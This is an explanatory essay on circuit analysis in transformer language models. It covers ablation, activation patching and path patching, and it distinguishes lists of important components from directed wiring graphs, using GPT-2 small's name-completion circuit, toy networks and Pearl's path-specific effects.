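# Connectomic explanations of neural networks: which component feeds which

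## What are the parts of a network, and how does one part feed another?

A connectomic explanation of a neural network describes which internal parts pass information to which others when the network produces a particular behaviour. Knowing which parts matter is not enough. Someone who unplugs the devices of a heating system one at a time will learn that heating the house requires the thermostat, the boiler and the pump. They still won't know whether the thermostat switches on the boiler and the boiler starts the pump, or whether the thermostat controls both.

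The name comes from neuroscience. In *The Human Connectome*, Sporns, Tononi and Kötter (2005) proposed "connectome" as the word for a comprehensive description of the brain's elements and the connections between them. They pictured a table with a row for every sender and a column for every receiver, with a 1 where anatomists have confirmed a connection and a 0 where they have confirmed that there is none. Most of the human brain's wiring was unknown in 2005, and they thought it infeasible to trace an estimated 10¹⁵ connections between single neurons. This is an important limit to the analogy, because the engineers of an artificial network can print out every weight in it. They still do not know which of the connections a given behaviour uses.

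### The residual stream

Most research of this kind concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers have often used in experiments because of its size, has 12. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

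The wiring question comes from the way layers hand on their results. An attention head or MLP layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. If x₀ is the embedding, A₁ the summed output of the first layer's heads and M₁ the output of its MLP layer, then the vector after three layers is

x₃ = x₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + A₃ + M₃.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that all layers use to exchange information and that does no processing of its own. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for current language models, still starts from the same sum.

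Earlier researchers worked on image-recognition networks such as InceptionV1, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied in *Zoom In*. Each neuron in InceptionV1 combines the outputs of neurons in the layer before it, so an early neuron can influence a late one only through the layers in between. In a transformer, the first layer can feed the twelfth directly, because the first layer's output is still a separate term in the sum that the twelfth layer takes as input. A component in between can cancel that term by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, but otherwise the term stays.

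### Three ways into an attention head

An attention head reads from the residual stream by multiplying the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at each earlier one, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Queries and keys therefore determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable.

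The three inputs are linear functions of the stream, and the stream is a sum, so each input splits into one term per earlier component. For the query matrix W_Q of a head in the third layer,

query = W_Q x₀ + W_Q A₁ + W_Q M₁ + W_Q A₂ + W_Q M₂,

and A₁ and A₂ split again into the outputs of single heads. The keys and values divide in the same way. One early head can thus feed one later head by three different routes, with different consequences: a contribution to the query changes where the later head attends, while a contribution to the value changes what it copies. (The split is slightly idealised. Transformers rescale the vector before each block, a step called layer normalisation, and the scale depends on the whole sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat the rescaling as approximately fixed for a given input, which is the usual way round the problem.)

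GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and 12 MLP layers. A head in the last layer can receive input from the embedding, the 132 heads in earlier layers and the 11 earlier MLP layers. Each of these 144 senders can feed the head's query, key and value inputs, which makes 432 possible connections into a single head. The total for all heads, all MLP layers and the final logits is 32,491, without counting token positions separately. The architecture permits all of these connections, so a diagram of it shows very little about how the model performs a particular task.

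Many of these permitted connections may carry little or no signal. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, whereas a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can therefore write to parts of the space that do not overlap, and so not interact. Other connections may be strong in general but inactive on a particular prompt. An explanation has to identify the connections that produce the behaviour.

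### Nodes, edges and circuits

To state exactly which component feeds which, researchers draw the model's computation as a graph. Each node is a component, a part of the network that the researcher treats as a single unit. Each edge is an arrow from a sender to a receiver whose input includes the sender's output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this graph as directed and acyclic, which means that each arrow has a direction and no route leads back to its starting point, because information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes and edges, that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour.

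The definition leaves the choice of nodes open, and the two works that did most to establish the word "circuit" use different ones. Olah and colleagues used features, by which they meant directions in a layer's activation space, often single neurons, that stand for something recognisable, such as a curve at a certain angle. Their edges are the weights between features. In one example, a 5-by-5 grid of weights links an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation, and the strong positive weights in the grid lie along a curve. They presented the scheme as a set of deliberately speculative claims.

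Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used attention heads as the nodes in *Interpretability in the Wild*, their study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. They noted that this definition is coarser than Olah's. A head may do several things, and an edge from one head to another doesn't show which of those things the second head uses. The researchers didn't treat MLP layers as nodes, so a connection they called "direct" may run through an MLP layer. If MLP layers were also nodes, that connection would be two edges.

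Both conventions are still in use, and the definition in Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey allows nodes to be either components or features. The survey also separates two aims that researchers describe with the word "circuit". Some look for the subgraph behind a capability, which they define by a dataset of prompts, and others trace how the model arrived at its output on one prompt. I don't expect the two graphs to be the same, since a connection that matters for one prompt may be unimportant on average.

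### Removing a component

The simplest test of whether a component matters is to remove it and run the model again. Wang and colleagues used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Their main measure was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Averaged over 100,000 prompts of this form, GPT-2 small's logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

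The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because every other token in the vocabulary also gets some of the probability. The logit difference compares only the two names, so a component that makes names more likely in general raises both logits and leaves the difference unchanged. This suits a study of how the model chooses between Mary and John, but it would miss a component that establishes that a name should come next.

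An experimenter who removes a component has to replace its output with another vector, because later layers use that output. Researchers call this replacement an ablation, and they have used three main substitutes.

Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value. If a head's output has a large constant part, later components may depend on that constant as an offset, and zeroing the head then disturbs them for reasons unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues also found the results noisy.

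Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The average keeps information that is constant across the set, such as the fact that a head outputs some name, and removes information that varies, such as which name it is, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Every prompt in their task repeats one name, and the model needs that fact to find the answer. Averaging over the task prompts would have preserved it, so they used sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names and no repetition. They also averaged within each template so that each position always held the same part of speech.

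Resampling replaces the component's output with its output on one other prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument for this method, which is that zeros and averages both push the model too far from activations that could actually occur. A head might never produce the average of a hundred vectors, but it does produce the resampled output, though in another context. Resampling also brings in information from the other prompt, so choosing that prompt deserves as much care as choosing a reference set.

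### Activation patching

The experiment is usually called activation patching when the substitute comes from a second prompt chosen to contrast with the first. For the sentence about Mary and John, a suitable counterfactual prompt would be "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". It has the same grammar and length, but no repeated name and no single right answer.

The experimenter first runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and stores the output of the head under study. The experimenter then runs the model on the reference prompt, but replaces that head's output with the stored one before it is added to the residual stream. The model computes everything after that point as usual. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls sharply, the head's normal output carried information the answer depended on. If the difference barely changes, the head's output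 either did not differ in a relevant way between the two prompts or did not matter.

The swap also works in the other direction, so that the output from the reference prompt goes into a run on the counterfactual prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the two directions "noising" and "denoising". Noising puts counterfactual values into the reference run to test whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts reference values into the counterfactual run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two can identify different parts. In a stylised example built around the words "Nobel" and "Peace", noising identifies the word embeddings, a head in the first layer and a neuron in the second, while denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's restored value already reflects everything that fed it in the reference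 run, so the earlier parts don't need restoring.

A large effect in these experiments is good evidence that a component matters for those prompts and that substitute, but a small effect is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but could no longer do it when they removed all the later MLP layers together. They also found heads that took over copying the name only after the usual heads were removed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists such redundant circuits among the main limits of patching, along with inserted values that are incompatible with the rest of the run. It recommends checking the result on held-out prompts and patching unrelated parts as a control.

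Activation patching estimates what Ferrando and colleagues call a component's total effect. Even a large and repeatable effect doesn't show which route it took through the network, because the altered output enters the running sum, and every later component takes its input from that sum. If patching a head lowers the logit difference, the head may have acted directly on the logits, through the query of one later head, or through several MLP layers at once. Path patching, a finer intervention, separates these routes by replacing a component's output only along chosen paths.

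## What does a directed graph claim that a list of parts does not?

A researcher who has tested heads only by activation patching can list the ones that matter, but needs more evidence to draw arrows between them, because an arrow means that one head feeds another.

Mechanistic Validity, a May 2026 website with no named author, proposes a way to keep the two claims apart. It sorts existing measurements by the conclusions they support, without adding new ones, and asks researchers to state before an experiment which kind of conclusion they want to draw. It calls a list of parts a "topographic" claim, about where in the network a behaviour happens, and a directed graph a "connectomic" claim. These two definitions are precise enough to use, though several of the site's rules are flawed.

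### The two definitions

Take a set C of components. Under Mechanistic Validity's *Implementational Mode* pages, the topographic claim that C is involved in a behaviour means that, for every component c in C,

effect of ablating c > τ.

The effect is the change in a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, and the researcher chooses the threshold τ. Neighbouring components outside C should show little effect under the same treatment. According to the site, researchers should also use at least two ablation methods. They should name their search procedure too, because different procedures can return different sets for the same behaviour.

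The connectomic definition starts from a directed graph with components V and edges E. For every edge (u, v) in E,

effect of replacing u's output only on its way into v > τ.

Every other component that reads u's output still gets the normal value. Barez and colleagues write the effect as the model's score on the normal run minus its score on the run with the altered edge.

A list of a circuit's edges also identifies its nodes. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats a circuit as a yes-or-no mask over components and edges, and selecting the edge (u, v) automatically includes u and v. A list of components, however, does not determine the edges between them. The site's sample topographic claim lists ten heads of GPT-2 small, spread over five layers. Heads in the same layer can't feed one another, which leaves 39 pairs in which one head could feed the other. The list is therefore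 compatible with 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, different sets of edges.

In *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014), intervening on a node is a special case of intervening on edges, in which every edge leaving the node gets the same new value. Intervening on edges also lets an experimenter send different values to different receivers. Interventions on whole paths are more general still, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) calls a description by paths "strictly more expressive" than one by nodes. As *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) points out, patching one edge alters all the paths that share it, so a graph of edges can leave open which complete routes from input to output carry the behaviour.

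A graph gives more detail than a list, but a correct graph may not contain a correct topographic claim. Suppose A = x, B = A, C = A and y = B − C. With x = 1, the output is 0. Replacing A's value by 0 only on its way into B gives y = −1, and replacing it only on its way into C gives y = 1, so both edges have an effect. Setting A itself to 0 changes both copies and leaves y at 0, so A fails the ablation test even though both of its edges pass theirs. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that researchers often add the requirement that every node in a circuit must affect the output when ablated, even a node with no direct edge to the output.

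### Two networks with the same parts

Two very small networks show what the list leaves out. Each takes a number x and returns a number y.

- Chain: A = x, B = A, y = B.
- Conjunction: A = x, B = x, y = A·B.

With x = 1, both return 1. Let ablation mean setting a value to 0.

| Intervention | y in the chain | y in the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate B | 0 | 0 |
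| Replace A by 0 only on its way into B | 0 | 1 |

Ablating A brings the output to 0 in both networks, in the chain because B copies A, and in the conjunction because one factor of the product becomes 0. Ablating B also brings the output to 0 in both. The set {A, B} is therefore the correct topographic answer for both networks. The networks differ only in the last row. In the conjunction, B takes its value from x, so changing what A sends B has no effect. If A and B were transformer components, with A in an earlier layer, the residual stream would still provide a route from A to B, but B's weights would give A's term no effect.

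While x = 1, replacing one component cannot distinguish the two networks, whatever value is substituted. Replacing A by any number a gives y = a in both networks, and replacing B by any number b gives y = b in both. An experimenter who replaces whole components and observes only y must therefore replace both at once. Setting A to 0 while holding B at its usual value of 1 gives y = 1 in the chain and y = 0 in the conjunction. The experimenter can also change the input. With x = 0, both networks return 0, but setting A to 1 raises y to 1 in the chain and leaves it at 0 in the conjunction, where B is still 0. So ablating components on one input can miss a difference that appears on another.

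The experimenter can also keep x at 1, ablate A and measure B, which falls to 0 in the chain and stays at 1 in the conjunction. This test is enough when there are only two components. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates the problem that arises with a third component, using a case where A feeds B both directly and through C. Changing A and measuring B then gives the total effect, including whatever passes through C. Changing only the value on the edge from A to B isolates the direct effect.

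The difference matters when modifying the network. Correcting a fault in A's output also corrects B's output in the chain, but leaves it unchanged in the conjunction. The list {A, B} gives no basis for predicting which will happen.

### Evidence for an edge

Mechanistic Validity lists four kinds of evidence for a connectomic claim. The essential one is a path-level effect, which path patching can show but activation patching can't.

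Patching the claimed path should also have a substantially larger effect than patching other paths of the same length. If altering u's output has about the same effect whichever component receives it, the experiment shows that u matters but little about v in particular. A component with a strong output may have some effect along almost any path, so without this requirement, a low threshold would add an arrow to the graph for each of those paths.

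Evidence for an edge from u to v must also show its direction, so corrupting u should affect v more than corrupting v affects u. Agreement with composition scores is optional but strengthens the case. These scores use the weight matrices to estimate how strongly one head's output can enter another's input.

The site also lists evidence that is too weak to establish an edge. Layer order, the most tempting kind, shows only that the residual stream offers a route, as it does from every head in layer 5 to every head in layer 9. An attention pattern is suggestive at best. A later head may attend to a position where an earlier head has written, but the vector there is a sum of many outputs, and the later head may be using a different one. Correlated activity is also too weak. In the conjunction above, A and B have identical values on every input because both copy x, yet no signal passes between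 them. The site also calls for re-testing edges found by automatic search, using path patching on prompts the search didn't use.

The site's worked example may not follow these rules. It uses the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for sentences like the one about Mary and John. The site claims an edge from heads that detect a repeated name to "S-inhibition heads", which turn the attention of later heads away from that name. As evidence, it cites path patching and composition scores in the top 5% of all pairs of heads. But Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the same circuit marks this connection as inferred from layer order and never directly patched. If that is right, the edge would rest on layer order, which the site rules out as evidence.

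The case study is probably the page in error, because Wang and colleagues describe using path patching at every stage to trace the circuit backward from the logits. But the worked example isn't reliable either, since it names five S-inhibition heads and Wang and colleagues found four. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* page also gives a sample verdict that treats the whole circuit as only a topographic finding. The site is more useful for its definitions than for facts about particular circuits.

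### Problems with the rules

In a transformer, the requirement of direction rules out almost nothing, because within one forward pass no change to a head in layer 7 can reach a head in layer 5. The worked example nevertheless reports, as evidence, that corrupting a layer-7 head leaves the attention of a layer-5 head unchanged. That result was certain before the experiment. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) recommends asking how likely a method is to reveal that a hypothesised mechanism is absent. This test could never reveal that, because two heads with no connection at all would also pass.

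The site adds that the comparison should control for layer order, but it doesn't explain what would be left to compare. Direction can be a real finding in a network with loops, or when a transformer generates several tokens. Each new token becomes part of the next input, so a late head can influence an early one.

A more serious problem is that the site's topographic page counts an experiment that does not test the arrows as support for upgrading a list to a graph. In this experiment, researchers ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, that is good evidence that the listed parts are sufficient, which single ablations cannot show. But every connection among those parts stays in place during the test, so the result is no evidence about which part feeds which.

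Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in this way. They called it a subgraph, with nodes and edges, but defined its output as the model's output after ablating all the nodes outside the circuit. The edges don't affect this calculation, so two researchers who drew entirely different arrows among the same 26 heads would get the same score. The chain and the conjunction are an extreme case. {A, B} already contains every component, so there is nothing to ablate, and both networks return the correct output.

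The corresponding test for a graph has to disable the connections that the researcher left out, including those between components on the list. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues run a similar test. They hypothesize that a certain set of paths is important and the rest are not, then feed a different input to every path in the rest. If the output changes, the hypothesis is incomplete. Their first hypothesis about how a small two-layer transformer continues repeated text explained 28.2% of the effect under study, and a revised set of paths explained 48.6%.

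Mechanistic Validity's definition requires every edge in the graph to matter but sets no condition on missing edges. A graph with only one genuine edge would satisfy it, even if the behaviour depended on fifty more. For the topographic claim, the site does require that neighbouring components show little effect, so the connectomic claim, supposedly the stronger of the two, is weaker in this respect. Most readers of a circuit diagram will assume that a missing edge means the connection matters little, and a researcher who doesn't intend that should say so.

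The site's ranking of claims has a different fault. Mechanistic Validity orders six kinds of claim by how much they commit the researcher to. From least to most, these are claims about the set of components, the wiring, the function of each component, what information the network encodes, what procedure it follows, and what problem it solves and why. The site calls this a partial order, which would allow two kinds of claim to be unranked relative to each other, but it ranks all six in a single line and says that each makes "strictly more commitments" than the one before it.

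A researcher can know what a component does without knowing what feeds it. The site's example of a functional claim describes a head that lowers the score of tokens the model already assigns high probability, and it mentions no other head. In a real case, Wang and colleagues checked that three heads copy names by passing the vectors for names through each head's own weights and looking at the resulting predictions. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test does not depend on which earlier heads supply those three with information.

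In both small networks, A and B each copy their input, so knowing their functions isn't enough to tell whether B's input is A or x. The functions can't be inferred from the wiring either, since an arrow from A to B is compatible with B copying A, doubling it or reversing its sign. Function and wiring are better treated as separate findings, each of which adds information to a list of parts.

The site seems inconsistent on this point. Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* page gives another route upward, which goes from implementation to function using evidence from the weights and never mentions wiring. Its taxonomy page gives a different list of seven modes, which omits the connectomic one. The more durable part of the scheme, which doesn't require a ranking, is the rule that evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish another without additional evidence specific to that other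 claim.

### Entities, activities and organisation

The distinction between parts and wiring comes from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience. According to Mechanistic Validity's summary, the philosopher Carl Craver held in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that a mechanistic explanation must specify entities, their activities, and their organisation in space, time and causal order, so a list of entities is not enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same definition and argues that it captures what research on the internals of neural networks aims for.

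A topographic claim identifies the entities in Craver's scheme, and a connectomic claim adds their organisation, or at least the causal part of it. A graph that uses one set of nodes for all the words of a sentence doesn't show where in the sentence the signal travels, which is the closest thing a transformer has to spatial organisation. Neither kind of claim describes the activities. This is another reason to doubt the single ranking, since Craver's scheme requires activities and organisation separately.

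Craver and David Kaplan later proposed that a model explains something only if its variables correspond to components of the mechanism and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. A list of parts contains no dependencies, so it can meet only the first requirement. A directed graph claims more than a list because the dependencies it shows can also be wrong.

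William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* is the usual reference for "localisation", but interpretability researchers have changed the word's meaning. As Kästner and Crook (2024) explain in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, decomposition originally meant breaking a phenomenon down into sub-functions, and localisation meant assigning a sub-function to a particular part of the system. A topographic claim is not a localisation in this sense, because it does not specify what a part does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define localisation as finding which parts of a network matter, whatever those parts compute. They allow the parts to be paths, so a wiring diagram is a localisation by their definition.

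According to Mechanistic Validity's summary of Bechtel and Richardson, localisation fails when a function is spread over many parts, and decomposition fails when parts interact nonlinearly. Moving from nodes to edges removes neither difficulty. In the conjunction, setting A's value to 0 on the edge to the output removes the whole output, and so does setting B's to 0. The two effects add up to 2, although the original output was only 1.

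*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) defines the interaction of two edges as their joint effect minus the sum of their individual effects, which in this case is 1 − 2 = −1. Suppose instead that either signal alone is enough to produce the output. Patching one edge has no effect and patching both has an effect of 1, so the interaction is +1. A rule that gives each edge one score and compares it with a threshold, such as Mechanistic Validity's connectomic definition, would discard both edges, although the output depends on having at least one of them.

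There may also be no single correct set of parts to connect. Williams and colleagues criticise the hope of finding a network's one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules. Each can be a component at one level and contain a mechanism at the next, and the useful level depends on what the biologist wants to explain or change. Similarly, an edge between two attention heads is a claim about heads, so a researcher who divides the heads into smaller units will have to draw and test new edges.

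### Is finding the parts enough?

Vilas and colleagues complain that a great many studies of neural networks find components with a causal effect on some behaviour and present the result as a mechanistic explanation, even though parts of the explanation are missing. A study may identify a neuron without specifying how it operates. It may also map an entire circuit without breaking it down into a sequence of parts and what each one does, so the complaint applies to some wiring diagrams as well as to lists of parts. Vilas and colleagues cite the work by Wang and colleagues as a good example of a more complete explanation.

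They worry mainly that an incomplete mechanism can create a false sense of understanding. They cite research on how a GPT model recalls facts. Experimenters had found that the network's middle layers carry factual information, but this turned out to be a poor guide to which layers to edit in order to change a fact. They think researchers may have misjudged what the layers did because nobody had explained, step by step, how the model produced its answer.

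Vilas and colleagues draw a parallel with speech processing. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved, but understood them much better once they had hypotheses about the computational steps. Vilas and colleagues also see a reason for caution about wiring in the history of the brain's connectome. Some of its supporters expected a sufficiently detailed map to eventually reveal how the brain produces thought. Vilas and colleagues side with critics who think the project promised too much, partly because circuits rarely match cognitive operations one to one.

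Other researchers defend localisation as a legitimate result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call it "a natural first step" towards analysing mechanisms. Mechanistic Validity considers it the appropriate default reading of any ablation experiment, with "nothing lesser about it", and notes that researchers located many of the field's best-known components before they could characterise them. Vilas and colleagues concede much of this, accepting that an explanation with gaps, which they call a mechanistic sketch, can be tested and guide later work as long as a more complete explanation remains the goal. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what researchers may call their results.

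Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires knowledge of a system's functional organisation, because testing can't cover every input the system will meet. Their example also shows how useful a partial explanation can be. Sticking a label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classify the apple as a phone. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. The discovery identified some components and what they respond to, and as Kästner and Crook tell it, the explanation did not need a graph of connections.

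Finding a list of parts first also reduces the work of finding a graph. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) describes a search in two stages. The first removes nodes as long as the model keeps a set share of its original performance, such as 80%. The second works backward from the last layers, testing the edges between the remaining nodes one at a time, then drops any node left without an edge. A circuit of 26 heads has at most 325 pairs to test, or 975 connections if queries, keys and values count separately, compared with 32,491 in all of GPT-2 small. However, the second stage can only connect nodes that the first stage kept. In the network where y = B − C, ablating A changes nothing, so the search would discard A before testing either of its edges.

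## How is a single connection tested by intervention?

Activation patching changes a component's output for every later component. To test a single connection, the experimenter needs a way to change that output for one later component and leave it the same for the others.

### Two routes through a small network

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the idea with a network of two layers. The first layer computes f₀(x) and adds it to x. The second computes f₁ of that sum and adds the result to the stream, so the output is

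G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

Let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = 3z, with a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0. On the reference input, f₀ returns 2, the stream then holds 3, f₁ returns 9, and the output is 12.

Activation patching replaces f₀'s output with its counterfactual value, 0, everywhere. The output becomes 3·(0 + 1) + 0 + 1 = 4, so the patch removes 8. f₀(x) occurs twice in the formula, once inside f₁ and once outside. Replacing only the inner copy gives 3·(0 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 6, which removes 6. Replacing only the outer copy gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, which removes 2. Three quarters of the first layer's effect therefore goes through the second layer, and the rest goes straight to the output.

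### The five steps of path patching

Nobody can edit a real transformer's formula by hand like this, so Wang and colleagues get the same separation by storing and swapping activations. They named this procedure path patching. It needs a reference prompt, a counterfactual prompt, a sender head and one or more receivers. A receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.

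1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Prepare another run on the reference prompt. Give the sender its output from the counterfactual prompt, and freeze every other head at its output from the reference prompt.
3. Carry out that run, letting the MLP layers and layer normalisations recompute as usual.
4. Save the value that each receiver would have had in this run.
5. Run the model on the reference prompt once more, with the sender back to normal. Replace only the receivers by their saved values, let everything after them recompute, and measure the logit difference.

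Wang and colleagues measured the edge's importance by how much the logit difference fell, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks detours through them, because a frozen head can't respond to the altered signal. The frozen heads also block the receiver's own influence on the answer, so the last run is necessary. The final number depends on how much the sender changes the receiver and how much the changed receiver alters the output, so a strong connection into a head that the task doesn't use will score close to zero.

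Because the MLP layers recompute, a "direct" edge between heads can still run through them. In the small network, suppose f₀ is a head, f₁ is an MLP layer and the receiver is the final stream. The direct effect of f₀ is 8 if f₁ recomputes, but only 2 if the experimenter freezes f₁ at 9. Both values are correct, but they measure different effects, because the choice of what to freeze defines the edge. Anyone comparing direct effects from two studies therefore has to check what each study held fixed.

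The procedure's name also varies. Ferrando and colleagues call it "edge patching" when it tests one edge and "path patching" when it is generalised to several, whereas Barez and colleagues use "path patching" when testing the effect of one edge.

Path patching is slow. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), an exhaustive test takes one run per connection for each prompt pair, so testing the 32,491 possible connections in GPT-2 small on 200 prompt pairs would take about 6.5 million runs. Researchers have therefore developed faster approximations, although *APP* (2025) still describes path patching as one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits.

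### Testing a set of paths

Wang and colleagues alter one connection and look for a drop in the model's performance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised this method into the test described earlier, which alters every path that a hypothesis leaves out.

They first rewrite the network so that no two paths share anything. Wherever several components use the same earlier result, they copy the part of the graph that produced it, and they repeat this until each path from input to output has an input of its own. The two-layer network has four paths:

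G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

When all four places have the same value, this is the original network. When x₃ = 0 and the others are 1, it returns 6, as calculated above.

Let G_H(x_r, x_c) be the output when the important paths get the reference input x_r and all the others get the counterfactual input x_c. The average unexplained effect is the average, over many pairs of inputs, of

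δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c)),

where δ measures how different two outputs are. Dividing by the average total effect, which is the same quantity when every path gets the counterfactual input, puts hypotheses on a common scale:

proportion explained = 1 − average unexplained effect / average total effect.

In the linear example, one hypothesis is that every path matters except the one through f₀ and then f₁. Altering that path changes the output from 12 to 6, so the unexplained effect is 6. The total effect is 12, because G(0) = 0, so the hypothesis explains 50%. This percentage can be negative if altering only some of the paths changes the output more than altering all of them.

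The experimenter gives every unimportant path the same counterfactual input, although each could get its own. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give several reasons for sharing one. Suppose three components compute the same thing and a later one averages their results. A shared counterfactual produces an average that could occur in normal operation, while three separate ones may produce a value the network never encounters. Sharing also saves computation, because the software can reuse stored results.

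Under this test, paths that cancel each other can also count as unimportant together, even if each has an effect alone. In the earlier example where A feeds both B and C and the output is B − C, the test would accept a hypothesis that leaves out both routes, while a test of single edges would keep both. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues regard leaving both out as the right answer, but only for the inputs tested, since the routes may not cancel on other inputs.

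The order of averaging and comparing also matters. The induction experiment described below compares the two outputs on each example and then averages the absolute differences, so errors in opposite directions add up. Wang and colleagues average the logit difference over all prompts before comparing, so such errors can cancel. This is sometimes useful. In prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger, for example, a model may favour one animal just because its name is common. Adding matched prompts that ask which is smaller cancels this preference and isolates the parts of the model that deal with size. But cancellation can also make a poor hypothesis look accurate.

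### Pearl's path-specific effect

Computer scientists defined this quantity well before anyone applied it to transformers. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) discusses a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. A researcher can isolate the pill's direct effect by holding pregnancy constant, but can't isolate the indirect effect by holding a variable constant, because the direct path has no intermediate variable.

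Pearl's solution is to switch off links instead of fixing variables. The researcher selects a set of links. Each variable receives a cause's new value if the link from that cause is selected, and the cause's reference value otherwise. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome. In the linear example, moving the input from 1 to 0 has a path-specific effect of −6 along the route through f₀ and f₁.

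Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues identify their G_H with Pearl's quantity, although Pearl also subtracts the outcome under the reference value. The labels are easy to confuse because the paths Pearl selects, which carry the change, are the ones that a hypothesis in the Goldowsky-Dill framework calls unimportant.

In medicine, path-specific effects are often impossible to measure because the researcher would need to know how the same patient would have responded both with and without the treatment. An experimenter can run a neural network on both inputs and combine the stored values in any way, and so can calculate these effects.

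### Why path effects need not add up

In the linear example, patching the two routes from f₀ separately removed 6 and 2, and patching f₀ itself removed 8. The effects add up only because both layers are linear. Now let f₁(z) = max(0, z − 2), so the second layer returns 0 unless its input is above 2. On the reference input, it receives 3 and returns 1, and the network's output is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

Two paths lead into f₁, one through f₀, which contributes 2, and one directly from x, which contributes 1. Patching the path through f₀ leaves f₁ with an input of 1, patching the direct path leaves it with 2, and patching both leaves it with 0. f₁ returns 0 in all three cases, which lowers the output by 1 each time. Patching both paths therefore has an effect of 1, although the separate effects add up to 2.

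The result also depends on the direction of the experiment. If the experimenter starts from the counterfactual run and restores one path, f₁ still receives at most 2 and nothing changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls this an AND gate. Putting counterfactual values into the reference run reveals both inputs, while restoring reference values one at a time reveals neither. For an OR gate, where either input alone is enough, the results are reversed.

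Pearl proved that, in all these cases, the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the *reverse* change. For the threshold version of f₁, moving x from 1 to 0 has an indirect effect of −1 through f₀. To find the reverse direct effect, we move x's own contribution from 0 to 1 while holding f₀ at 0. f₁ doesn't respond, so this effect is 0 and the total is −1 − 0 = −1. In a linear system, the reverse change has an equal and opposite effect, so the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

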